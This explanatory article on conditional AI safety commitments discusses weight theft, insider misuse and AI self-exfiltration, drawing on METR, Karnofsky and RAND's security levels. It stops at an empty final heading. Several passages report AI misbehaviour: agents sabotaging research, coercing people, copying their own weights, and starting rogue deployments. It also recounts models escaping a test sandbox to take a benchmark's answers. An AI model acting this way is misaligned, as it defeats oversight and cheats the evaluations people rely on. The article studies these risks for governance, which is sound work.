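# Conditional AI development commitments as a defence against model theft, misuse by the developer, and self-exfiltration

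## Three dangers that exist before a model is released

In AI governance, a conditional commitment is a promise to hold back a powerful AI model until certain safeguards are in place. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all made such promises, mostly in documents they write and publish themselves. Governments have since asked for more, and a few have begun to turn parts of these promises into law.

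A model exists for weeks or months before its release, and people inside the company work with it during that time. Somebody could steal it, the company's own people could misuse it, or the model could act against its developer's wishes and, in the extreme case, copy itself out of the company's control. Much of the attention goes instead to what happens after release, such as whether a chatbot will help a stranger build a weapon. A promise that takes effect only at release may do nothing about the earlier dangers.

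### Model weights and internal use

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights, which developers set through training. In pre-training, the first and longest stage, the model learns patterns from vast amounts of data. Later stages refine its skills and teach it how to respond to people. The *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Copying the file costs almost nothing by comparison, and whoever has it can run the model on their own or rented computers without repeating any of the training.

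Most of the stolen copy's protections are also missing or easy to remove. Some safeguards, such as filters on requests and answers, software that monitors accounts for abuse, and the ability to cut off a user, depend on the developer's machines, so the thief's copy runs without them. Others are in the weights themselves, because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a modest amount of further training on harmful examples (fine-tuning) can undo the refusals. Bengio and colleagues base this mostly on open-weight models, which companies such as Meta and DeepSeek publish for anyone to download. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it, has held up better against such retraining, though this can also remove useful abilities.

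Nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights by December 2025, according to the same report. The case for worrying about theft therefore rests on how valuable the weights are and how weak their defences are.

Internal use means use of a model inside the company that built it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) separates it from development because a model in internal use already does real work, but only for its maker. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) also counts private versions of a released model if these have greater abilities, wider access or weaker filters. This wider definition is more useful here because such versions are common. Developers keep "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, for research and for measuring what a model can do at its worst. Internal models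 may also have permissions that no customer would get, such as reading the company's private code or launching training runs.

Companies can use a model internally for a long time before releasing it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch. Anthropic had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in internal use from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. It then gave the model only to a small set of cybersecurity partners, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic had no plan at that point to sell it generally. A commitment that takes effect at release would never apply to a model that is never released. Delaney and colleagues think companies could withhold models more often, since a company whose model is good at AI research has a reason to keep it from competitors.

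### The dangers METR listed

In January 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Most company policies at the time, and most work by outside evaluators, including METR, centred on pre-deployment testing, which means checking a model shortly before its public release. Car makers run crash tests and drug companies run clinical trials for a similar reason: the risk falls mainly on the customer. The paper instead compares powerful AI with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which the law requires to be strongly secured long before anyone uses them. Merely possessing a powerful model, or using it in private, can put outsiders at risk, and METR named three ways this could happen.

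The first danger is that criminals or states could steal the weights, or the research secrets needed to build a similar model. Testing before release shows the developer how dangerous the model is, and so how well to guard it, but by then the weights have already been on the company's servers, perhaps for months. Much of this testing also checks whether refusals and filters hold up, and a thief can remove those. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) states that safeguards on deployment work only as long as the weights stay securely under the developer's control.

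Internal misuse is harmful use of a model by the developer's own staff or leadership. METR was concerned both with employees who have ideological or practical motives and with a few individuals deciding in secret how to use an extremely powerful system. Delaney and colleagues concentrate on the rogue employee or contractor, possibly working with a foreign government, whom a company has good reason to guard against. If the leaders misuse the model, however, the people who would have to enforce the company's commitment are the ones breaking it. In both cases, a test run after months of internal use cannot prevent misuse during those months. The test may also cover the wrong version of the model, since an insider may have access to the helpful-only one.

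The third danger is a model that pursues goals nobody intended. METR wrote that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, might sabotage research, win human supporters by persuasion or coercion, or self-exfiltrate, meaning copy their own weights to computers the developer does not control. Any of this could happen during internal use, and some of it during training, before release testing begins.

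This was largely conjecture in January 2025, but it is less so now. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models without their usual guardrails, one of them unreleased, had escaped an isolated test environment. They had then broken into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, which held the answers to the test they were taking. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that the public never had access to these versions. OpenAI described a break-in, not a self-exfiltration, but it happened at a stage that a check before release does not cover. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge.

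METR considered testing before release probably necessary, chiefly to guard against misuse by customers. It also asked developers to forecast what a planned model will be able to do, test it before widespread internal use at the latest, store the weights securely before starting work on a stronger model, monitor internal use, and protect whistleblowers.

Moving the tests earlier can still leave failures undetected, though. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods, which the company gave to a limited group of staff. Their use revealed failures that the pre-deployment evaluations had missed, and OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited access. Passing every test before internal use would therefore not have been enough, and the failures came to light partly because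 people were using the model. OpenAI took this as an argument for starting with small steps that it can reverse, though a strict regulator might take it as an argument against internal use altogether.

By late 2026 the companies accepted METR's premise. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson who told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

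### The parts of a conditional commitment

A conditional commitment, or if-then commitment, requires that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place before development or release continues. Bengio and colleagues apply the term to agreements and regulations as well as company promises, and Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, developed the idea at length in a 2024 paper. A frontier safety policy is a document in which a developer publishes a set of thresholds and safeguards.

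Such a promise needs four parts, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) has an example of each. The capability threshold is the level of ability that triggers the "then" part of the promise. For biology, OpenAI's "High" threshold is a model that gives someone with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The test is the set of evaluations that show whether a model has reached the threshold. The safeguards are the protections OpenAI must then add, such as refusals, monitoring and tighter security. The consequence is that OpenAI does not deploy the model until the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk.

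A commitment can fail if any one part is weak. If the threshold is vague, the company decides for itself whether a model has crossed it. Tests can miss an ability the model has, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes a reassuring result harder to trust. If the commitment sets no consequence, a company that fails to build its safeguards in time can carry on anyway.

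METR compared twelve companies' published policies in December 2025. Nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had both. Naver, Amazon and xAI had conditions only for deployment, Magic and NVIDIA had them only for development, and Cohere had neither. These counts do not show how firmly each company worded its commitments.

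### Four points at which a commitment can bind

A developer can promise to wait at four points: before training a model, before using it internally, before releasing it, and before publishing its weights. A company that releases a model through an app or a paid API keeps the weights, so it can watch for abuse, fix faults and withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it cannot recall them.

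A single policy can impose requirements at several stages. OpenAI's "High" threshold holds up deployment, while its "Critical" threshold requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. (OpenAI has been rewriting the framework that sets these thresholds since August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.) Google DeepMind's policy, as METR excerpts it, requires a review to approve the safety argument for models that can speed up AI research, both before external release and before large-scale internal use. For models that outsiders could misuse, it requires the review only before external release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage.

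| Danger | Before training | Before internal use | Before release | Before open publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Strongest point: there is nothing to steal yet | Some help: fewer people and machines need access | Little help: the weights already exist | Prevents the developer from giving everyone what a thief would want |
| Internal misuse | Helps, since no model exists to misuse | Main point: access rules and monitoring can start with the first user | None: insiders already have the model | None: insiders already have the model |
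| Unintended goals, including self-exfiltration | Helps, since misbehaviour can begin during training | Main point: containment and monitoring can come before wide access | Too late for events inside the company | Prevents copies that the developer cannot shut down |

The earlier points cover more of the table, but they are harder to use. Nobody can test a model that does not exist, so a promise that binds before training has to rely on a forecast. Bengio and colleagues note that some abilities emerge unexpectedly even when developers know everything about the training set-up. OpenAI tries to allow for this by applying its "Critical" safeguards to models it forecasts will reach the threshold. A company also gives up more by waiting at the earlier points. If it delays a release, it can still use the model to write code and do research, but if it delays training, it has no new model to use.

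The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test of the models' hacking abilities, the kind of test a conditional commitment depends on. Such tests can be dangerous, so some containment has to be ready before anyone knows whether the model has crossed the threshold.

### What a developer can undo by stopping

METR notes in a footnote that training a model is much harder to reverse than releasing it or using it internally. A company can stop customers from misusing a model through its public service by withdrawing it, and can end the risks from staff use by stopping that use. But once the company has trained the model, the weights exist, and without strong security somebody may steal them even if the company never trains or runs the model again.

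If a developer finds a dangerous ability in a newly trained model and keeps its promise by shelving the model, nobody at the developer can misuse it while it stays shelved, and it cannot copy itself because it is not running. Someone could still steal the model file. Shelving may make the file somewhat easier to guard, because fewer machines need a copy. Only deleting every copy would remove the danger, and the developer cannot delete a copy that a thief already has.

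A promise against theft is therefore most effective if security comes before training. RAND, an American research institute, grades that security on a five-step scale, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. Anthropic delayed the pre-training of a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, which draws on reporting by Axios.

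## 2023 to 2024: the first conditional commitments and what they said about theft

The first general account of conditional commitments, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), already included the idea that security has to come before training. METR published it that September under its former name, ARC Evals. "Responsible scaling policy" was METR's term for what is now usually called a frontier safety policy.

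METR credited Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, with many of the ideas and thanked Karnofsky for help with the framing. Its list of what a good policy needs includes the four parts described above (threshold, test, safeguards and consequence). It also includes accountability, which means that outsiders should be able to check that the company keeps its word, and that the company should not change the policy in a rushed or opaque way.

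METR hoped the conditional form would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry. Development would stop if dangerous abilities appeared and otherwise continue, so the two groups did not have to agree beforehand on how near the danger was. The approach depends on accurate tests, and METR admitted that the science of testing for catastrophic risks was very new.

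METR's main illustration was a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Its developer would have to stop all users, including its own staff, from getting that help, or else not use the model, even internally. The developer would also need security strong enough to prevent theft of the weights. METR said that a company that already had such a model and could not secure it should protect the weights as well as possible and build no more models like it until its security improved. METR also wanted strong security for models that could copy and sustain themselves, partly because such a model might steal its own weights.

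Anthropic published its policy a week before METR's account and credited METR with originating the framework. OpenAI followed in December 2023, and Google DeepMind had its Frontier Safety Framework by mid-2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies of this kind.

### One commitment, step by step

Karnofsky worked through a single example commitment in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy institute. He wrote the commitment himself instead of using a company's, so that commercial and legal aims would not complicate it.

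Karnofsky chose the danger of a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people know how to make such weapons, and fewer still would want to. An expert might be able to guide a novice remotely by answering questions and looking at photographs of the work. If a model could do the same, anybody with access to it would have expert help. He thought the best models of 2024 probably could not yet do this.

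He called the "if" part of the commitment a tripwire, another name for a capability threshold. He imagined an attacker with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep expertise. A model crosses the threshold if its advice gives this person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

Nobody can test this directly, because the experiment would mean releasing a weapon. Karnofsky described some substitutes. Novices could try tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless pathogen, some with the model's help and some without. Researchers could have a human expert play a future model over chat, to learn where a novice most needs advice. The easiest and most common method was to ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly is probably a poor adviser, but one that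 does well may still be far from the threshold.

If a model does cross the threshold, the developer has to meet two conditions:

- It may deploy the model only in ways that would make a determined attacker reliably fail to get the advice.
- It may store the model only where a terrorist would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights.

A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy the model "or even store" it. METR's 2023 illustration was less strict on this point, since it let the company keep the weights and protect them as best it could.

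Karnofsky needed both conditions because each blocks a different way of getting the same advice. Ordinary customers can often get past a model's refusals with carefully chosen prompts (jailbreaking), including when the weights are secure. And even if a model were impossible to jailbreak, a thief could still remove its refusals by fine-tuning.

The storage condition also affects timing. A developer that discovers the ability only after training has already broken the commitment, or must delete an expensive model. Karnofsky therefore concluded that the developer would probably have to pause when it saw warning signs, before the model reached the threshold. In its first policy, Anthropic planned to test a model each time effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold, and to set the tests to trigger about sixfold short of the dangerous level. A model that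 narrowly passed could then be scaled up fourfold before the next test and still be below that level. This margin depends on an accurate estimate of where the danger starts, and the early policies were rather vague about that.

The thief in the example is a terrorist. A government with its own weapons scientists gains little from a model that can coach a beginner, so the security condition fits the threat. A model with stronger abilities would attract more capable thieves. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (December 2024) proposed six thresholds. Two concern helping a moderately resourced state, one with chemical and biological weapons and the other with hacking. The other four are helping a novice make a weapon, as in the first paper, making mass persuasion much cheaper, finding or using software flaws much faster, and automating AI research. None covers a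 model's ability to escape, though Karnofsky listed protection against "rogue" AI among the safeguards a threshold might require.

Karnofsky included a threshold on his list only if the danger was plausible, might arrive fairly soon, could do damage in the tens of billions of dollars or more, and called for a safeguard that is hard to build. If a company can remove a risk quickly and cheaply, it should do so. Strong security for model weights can take years of preparation, so it suits a promise made in advance. He also wanted "limit evals", the hardest tests anyone could practically run, because easy tests stop being informative once models pass them. He offered this as a sketch without extensive evidence, and observed that the companies had published their own thresholds without explaining how they chose them.

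### What the example implies for open models

Read literally, the storage condition prohibits publishing the weights of any model past the threshold, and Karnofsky wrote that there was a case for stating this explicitly in a commitment.

He did not go as far as recommending it. Open models let outsiders do research, including safety research, without depending on a few companies for access. He thought some dangers might justify better security at a closed company but not the loss of these benefits. That is hard to reconcile with his example. If a company should delete a model because a terrorist might steal it, publishing the same model is hard to justify unless the benefits are very large. He hoped, more modestly, that people would argue about which abilities make publication too dangerous, rather than whether open models are good or bad in general. Representatives of Meta, then the best-known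 publisher of open models, had said the company was not committed to releasing weights in every case.

### How the promises were supposed to work

Karnofsky restated his three original aims in February 2026, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He is not a neutral witness, because by then he had worked at Anthropic for a year and led the rewriting of its policy, and he is married to the company's president.

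The first conditional commitments were mainly meant to be a forcing function, a pressure that makes a company act by a certain point. Once a company has written that a model is unsafe to train without certain protections, reaching that model without them would be embarrassing, so managers hire people and set priorities early. Because the pressure comes from wanting to avoid embarrassment, it works even if the promise is not ironclad. It is useful for security, which involves many teams that have other things to do.

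There is some evidence that this happened. By 2024 Anthropic had said that its security team, among others, had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of being ready for the next level of its policy. Karnofsky later said he believed the policy had made Anthropic's models more resistant to jailbreaks for the uses the company most feared. He was less sure that it had helped against theft. It brought more security staff and more attention to weights, but he worried that the company had neglected duller, general security work as a result. He also admitted that he had once underestimated how hard it is to protect weights from the strongest attackers. These are one insider's judgements, with no similar company to compare against, though he had little reason to invent his doubts about security.

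The second goal was to try out rules that governments could later adopt. In 2024 Karnofsky imagined one or two years of voluntary policies, followed by formal standards and outside audits, with regulation perhaps two years away. Part of this has happened in California, where Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks that cover thresholds for catastrophic risk and the security of unreleased weights. But in the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky wrote that there was far less political will than he had hoped to slow AI down where safety required it. His remaining goal was for companies to build shared knowledge by connecting particular abilities to particular dangers, making it easier to agree on whether a model was dangerous.

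He then said that a substantial voluntary pause without regulation behind it was "not a core goal". He thought a few developers far ahead of the rest might slow down somewhat because of their policies, but the three goals did not depend on this.

Many readers had understood the policies differently. One critic in the discussion reported that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to the mast", like Odysseus. Karnofsky replied that his own writing had always relied on government action and had allowed for exceptions. His 2024 paper supports this, since he warned there that voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

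Anthropic's own wording is harder to reconcile with this. The 2023 policy committed the company to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to meet the safety requirements. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the original as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Karnofsky pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if competitors made no similar promises. He also accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had promised to pause alone.

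### The escape clause

METR had seen from the start that cautious companies might slow down while incautious ones moved ahead as fast as they could. It suggested that policies include an exception. A developer could continue past its own limits if it believed the risk from other developers' scaling was unacceptably high and had exhausted every other way of preventing that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. Even then, it could continue only "in some scenarios", and would have to keep working with governments on limits for all developers, including itself.

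The company would also have to make an uncomfortable declaration to its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe. It would have to say that AI systems, including its own, posed an immediate risk of catastrophe, not a hypothetical one. METR called this "a dire situation" in its sample wording for companies. The company would be accountable for the decision, and would continue testing for dangerous abilities and working on protections.

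Karnofsky's 2024 paper has a much looser version, which lets a company stop keeping its commitments if a developer that does not keep them is merely close to building more capable models. The company does not have to declare anything. A footnote gives METR's stricter text.

By 2026 he thought the strict version had been a mistake in one respect. METR had assumed that tests would show when a model became dangerous, early enough to act on and clearly enough to persuade governments. In practice he found a wide grey zone in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but has no convincing evidence that it is high. Anthropic had been in that position for more than nine months after applying stronger safeguards in May 2025. Such a company cannot honestly declare an immediate catastrophic risk, so it would find the strict clause very difficult to use.

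The clause is also poorly suited to the risk of theft. It is meant to keep the more careful developer from falling behind, but a developer that trains stronger models than it can protect may be training them for whoever steals them. Karnofsky made the related point in 2024 that people willing to steal weights and run them with few precautions could gain an advantage in the race. METR asked companies using the clause to keep giving priority to protective measures, but set no minimum level of security.

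### Theft and deployment in the early policies

Anthropic (2023) stayed close to METR's outline on theft. It separated deployment risks, which come from using a model, from containment risks, which come from merely possessing one. Its examples of containment risks were a stolen model that helps its new owner build a weapon of mass destruction and a model that escapes on its own during internal use. The company had to have containment measures ready before it trained a model that posed such risks.

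The strictness of Anthropic's security commitments depended on the model's AI Safety Level (ASL), a scale loosely based on laboratory biosafety levels. For ASL-2, where it placed its 2023 models, Anthropic promised security against opportunistic attackers. For ASL-3, it promised that non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights and that states could not do so "without significant expense". This did not rule out theft by a state willing to spend heavily.

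OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated each danger from "low" to "critical". OpenAI promised to strengthen its security by the time a model's risk, measured without safeguards, reached "high", so that nobody could get around the safeguards by taking the weights. The framework described the necessary controls only in general terms and left OpenAI's own security team to assess them. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework had a scale of security measures based on RAND's, but left the company to decide case by case which measures went with which abilities.

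The companies also meant different things by "deployment". METR had written that a developer unable to prevent misuse should not deploy a model, even internally. OpenAI defined deployment as releasing a technology "for external impact". OpenAI would deploy only models whose risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards, but would continue developing models up to "high". Under these rules, staff could keep using a model that the company considered too dangerous to release.

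Anthropic's policy was the exception among the early ones because its deployment measures applied to internal as well as external use, and the company counted misuse by malicious or compromised insiders as a deployment risk. Anthropic promised internal usage controls for ASL-3 models, though an insider who controlled the company's decisions could presumably change those too.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, reviewed the Anthropic and OpenAI documents in *Scaling AI Safely* in 2024. It judged them better than nothing and worth encouraging, but too vague and not cautious enough. For instance, Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold was a model that would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophic misuse, a phrase that reasonable people could interpret differently. Since safeguards are expensive, a company has a reason to choose the more convenient interpretation.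 The Federation also feared that such policies might make regulation seem less urgent.

### What the policies had in common, and what has changed

METR first compared the policies in August 2024, when there were three. By December 2025, its *Common Elements* covered twelve, and all except Naver's had measures for securing weights. Fewer had conditions for halting deployment or development, so several companies had promised security without promising to halt until it was in place.

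The promises also vary a good deal in strength:

- G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, would pause further development of a model if it could not reach the required level of security.
- Meta would protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as was technically feasible and "commercially practicable".
- Google DeepMind recommended RAND's second level for models that help with weapons or cyberattacks. It could also accept security equal to that of similar models, or decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweighed the risks.
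- Anthropic, in the version METR compared, would delete the weights of a model if it could not reach its ASL-3 security standard or find an adequate interim measure.

Anthropic's promise comes closest to Karnofsky's rule against even storing such a model. Google DeepMind's second option gives weak protection if every company's security is poor, because each can cite the others' poor security to justify its own.

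Later versions covered more internal use. OpenAI's April 2025 framework applies to AI agents used only inside the company if they are a substantial advance in capability, and Google DeepMind added the review described earlier, which takes place before large-scale internal use.

All three of the original policies have changed. OpenAI replaced its beta version in April 2025, and its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* introduced separate reports on whether the company's safeguards work. Google DeepMind's policy had reached version 3.0 when METR made its comparison. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions from September 2023 to July 2026, including the February 2026 rewrite that dropped the unilateral promise to pause. METR compared version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, so its count of companies with conditions for halting development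 includes an Anthropic promise that is no longer in force.

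## 2024 to 2026: what it takes to stop a thief

In their first policies, the companies promised strong security but said little about what that would involve. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) gave them a scale for measuring it and described who might steal a model, how they might do it, and what it would take to stop them.

RAND considered only the weights and left out other secrets, such as the training data and the architecture (the structure of the network), for two reasons. First, a thief who has the weights needs little else. Running a model of that period cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), and the thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. Second, weights are easier to guard, because the file takes up terabytes and most people who work with a model never need to read the file itself,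 whereas an engineer can memorize an architecture.

### How a thief could reach the weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. The rest came from national security agencies, the security industry, independent AI work and the study of insider threats. With their help, the researchers sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources, then listed the routes each group might take. They kept a route if they found a real attack that had used it, or if several experts said such attacks had happened in secret. For newer routes, mostly ones specific to AI, they accepted the view of most of the experts who commented.

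The experts next scored each route from 1 to 5 for each group. A score represents the chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with basic security. The final scores are roughly the middle of the experts' opinions, not a calculated average.

The catalogue has 38 routes in nine categories. Many are familiar, such as exploiting software flaws, stealing passwords, or finding a less carefully stored copy of the weights. Others depend on people or physical access, such as bribing or blackmailing an employee, getting an accomplice hired, planting a device in an office, or tampering with equipment before a supplier delivers it. The list extends to an armed break-in and a military takeover. A few routes are specific to AI, including attacks on machine-learning software and distillation, which means training a copy on a model's outputs.

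Strong defences against one kind of attack do not make up for weak defences against another. The breach of LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier, but the computer still had the old version.

Eight of the routes are probably out of reach for criminals and insiders but feasible for states. RAND also thought its scores might understate the danger from states. The most capable states keep their best methods secret and often go unnoticed inside a network for years. They also reuse their tools, so each further attack takes few extra resources. Each score is for a single operation, so the chance that somebody succeeds is higher if many groups try.

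### The five security levels

Each level describes the security needed to stop one of the five groups, and each includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, commercial security products, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Weights kept only on servers, logs of sensitive access, outside security reviews |
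| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | Few people with access, copy-resistant software for using the weights, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, eight independent layers |

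SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considered them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. SL3 does, partly by letting authorised staff use the model through software that stops them copying the model file. SL3 is also the first level where security against theft helps against internal misuse, but only a little, because an employee who is allowed to use a model can still use it for something harmful.

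The hardware limits in SL4 rely on the size of the weights file. If the weights took up one terabyte, for example, and the only connection out of the secure area carried one megabyte per second, copying them would take more than eleven days, even if the thief used the entire connection and nobody noticed. A model's ordinary answers are short texts and need much less capacity. Some of the experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would not work and would seriously hamper legitimate use.

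SL4 also includes confidential computing, which protects data while a processor is working on it, so that someone who controls the machine cannot simply read the weights from memory. Nearly all the experts agreed that this was the next step, though the technology was not ready for large-scale use in 2024.

RAND defined SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations, which is more cautious than its wording for the lower levels, which "can likely" stop the operations they are meant to stop. It did not believe that off-the-shelf products could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. It wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible", and that implementing all the measures would probably require help from national security agencies.

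The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more at each level above. Some believed SL3 would stop any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. Some said a company had to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. A company that promises SL4 is therefore promising measures whose effect experts still dispute.

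RAND left companies and governments to decide which security level a given model needs, so the levels can supply the "then" part of a conditional commitment but not the "if". SL5 supports Karnofsky's point about preparing early, because reaching it would mean rethinking how companies build data centres, and some of the measures could take years.

### Whether SL5 is possible yet

Lisa Thiergart's talk *Security* (2025) described the SL5 Task Force, which she co-leads. The group of about 40 people from across the industry wants American AI companies to have the option of SL5 within three years. She said that reaching SL5 would require companies and government to work together, which she did not think necessary for the lower levels.

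Much of the difficulty is that government security methods do not suit AI companies. Many of the companies' technical staff are not US citizens, and official security clearance takes too long. An AI company would lose too much productivity if it limited what each person knows as strictly as intelligence agencies do. Few engineers would agree to live beside a remote data centre. Thiergart thought the effort was about three years late, and did not know whether a company could still serve customers from a system at SL5.

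RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, describes an SL5 facility for running a trained model, which RAND believes developers could build now with proven technology. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, uses devices that let data flow in only one direction, and relies on mathematical proof that critical components behave as intended. Users must accept limited connections, software that doesn't change and little physical access. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

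This is a real advance on "currently not possible", but it does not cover training. Researchers change their software constantly while training a model and need far more flexibility than this design allows. A company might use such a facility to hold a finished model that it considers too dangerous to run elsewhere, but the facility would not have protected the model during training. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, still ranks protecting weights from the strongest attackers among the hardest problems in AI security. It proposes, among other things, hardware that keeps custody of the weights and could also let outsiders check whether a developer was keeping promises about access and deployment.

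### Where companies stand, and what thieves have taken

Companies do not publish their security levels. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, a few might be starting on SL4, and some were much further behind. This is one informed person's impression, and it is well over a year old. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 security measures in May 2025 and had restricted computing clusters by late 2026.

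TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a harsher assessment, which found that neither existing data centres nor the labs themselves could stop a capable state from stealing weights. Bengio and colleagues wrote more cautiously that data centres "may be unable" to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and that companies lack governments' classified information about threats. A company may therefore be unable to tell whether it has met a commitment to keep states out.

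The record of confirmed thefts consists of ideas and documents, not weights:

- Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took details from discussions of the company's technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, according to Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024).
- In 2024 US prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with stealing more than 500 confidential files, including designs for the data centres in which Google trains its models. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* reports the allegation that he was secretly working for two AI start-ups in China, one of which he had founded.
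- On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found a recording device, hidden in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested one of its engineers the following week.
- In October 2026 eSecurity Planet reported that AI agents run by Cathedral, a security start-up, had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. Anthropic said the intrusion had not exposed model weights.

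The complaint in the OpenAI case alleges that the engineer planned to place more devices around the offices. OpenAI said the device found was built to avoid detection. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had "no indications" that he took weights, source code or customer data. Ifeng, a Chinese news outlet, reported in November that he had pleaded not guilty. RAND included both planted devices and eavesdropping in the routes it listed in 2024.

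RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing news reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Bengio and colleagues still knew of no confirmed weight theft at the end of 2025, so they evidently did not count these leaks as thefts, although the developers had lost control of the weights.

The lack of a confirmed theft is only limited evidence that none has happened. OpenAI told its staff and board about its 2023 breach but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual and had taken no customer data. The public learned of the breach more than a year later. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, had warned the board that the company was doing too little to keep out foreign governments. OpenAI disputed his account of its security. If a company can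 keep a known breach private for a year, outsiders are unlikely to hear of a state theft that the company has not noticed.

### Promising security that may not be achievable

Chris Painter, METR's policy director, discussed what this means for conditional commitments in a February 2025 talk, *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*. He said RAND's report had been very influential. Companies typically set their lower tiers at ordinary commercial practice, the next at roughly SL3, and the highest at a level that would keep out states.

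The problem is the highest tier, which requires keeping out a state. Painter said that people disagreed about whether a company could do this at all, or for how long, yet some model abilities would seem to call for it. His main example was a model that can automate AI research, since its developer could no longer say with confidence what the next model would be unable to do. If the required security does not exist, the commitment becomes a promise to stop indefinitely, and a company will be tempted to reinterpret it.

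Smaller companies face this problem sooner. Some frontier developers had fewer than 30 employees, and one person had told Painter that meeting the security requirements might mean halting the company's research and moving the whole team onto security. Painter asked security researchers to make strong protection much cheaper for such firms.

Painter had seen companies with such policies hire security staff they would not otherwise have hired, which gives some support to Karnofsky's idea of a forcing function. He advises companies on these policies, so he is well placed to see this but not disinterested.

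Painter also thought developers would quite likely feel pressure to exceed their own limits because somebody else was doing so. After the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that its models were close to the leading ones, companies were asking what to do if dangerous models already existed elsewhere. Missing safeguards add to that pressure, because a company whose security isn't ready can't continue without breaking its promise. If a company did exceed its limits, he wanted it to say so openly, as METR's escape clause requires.

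### A monthly chance of theft

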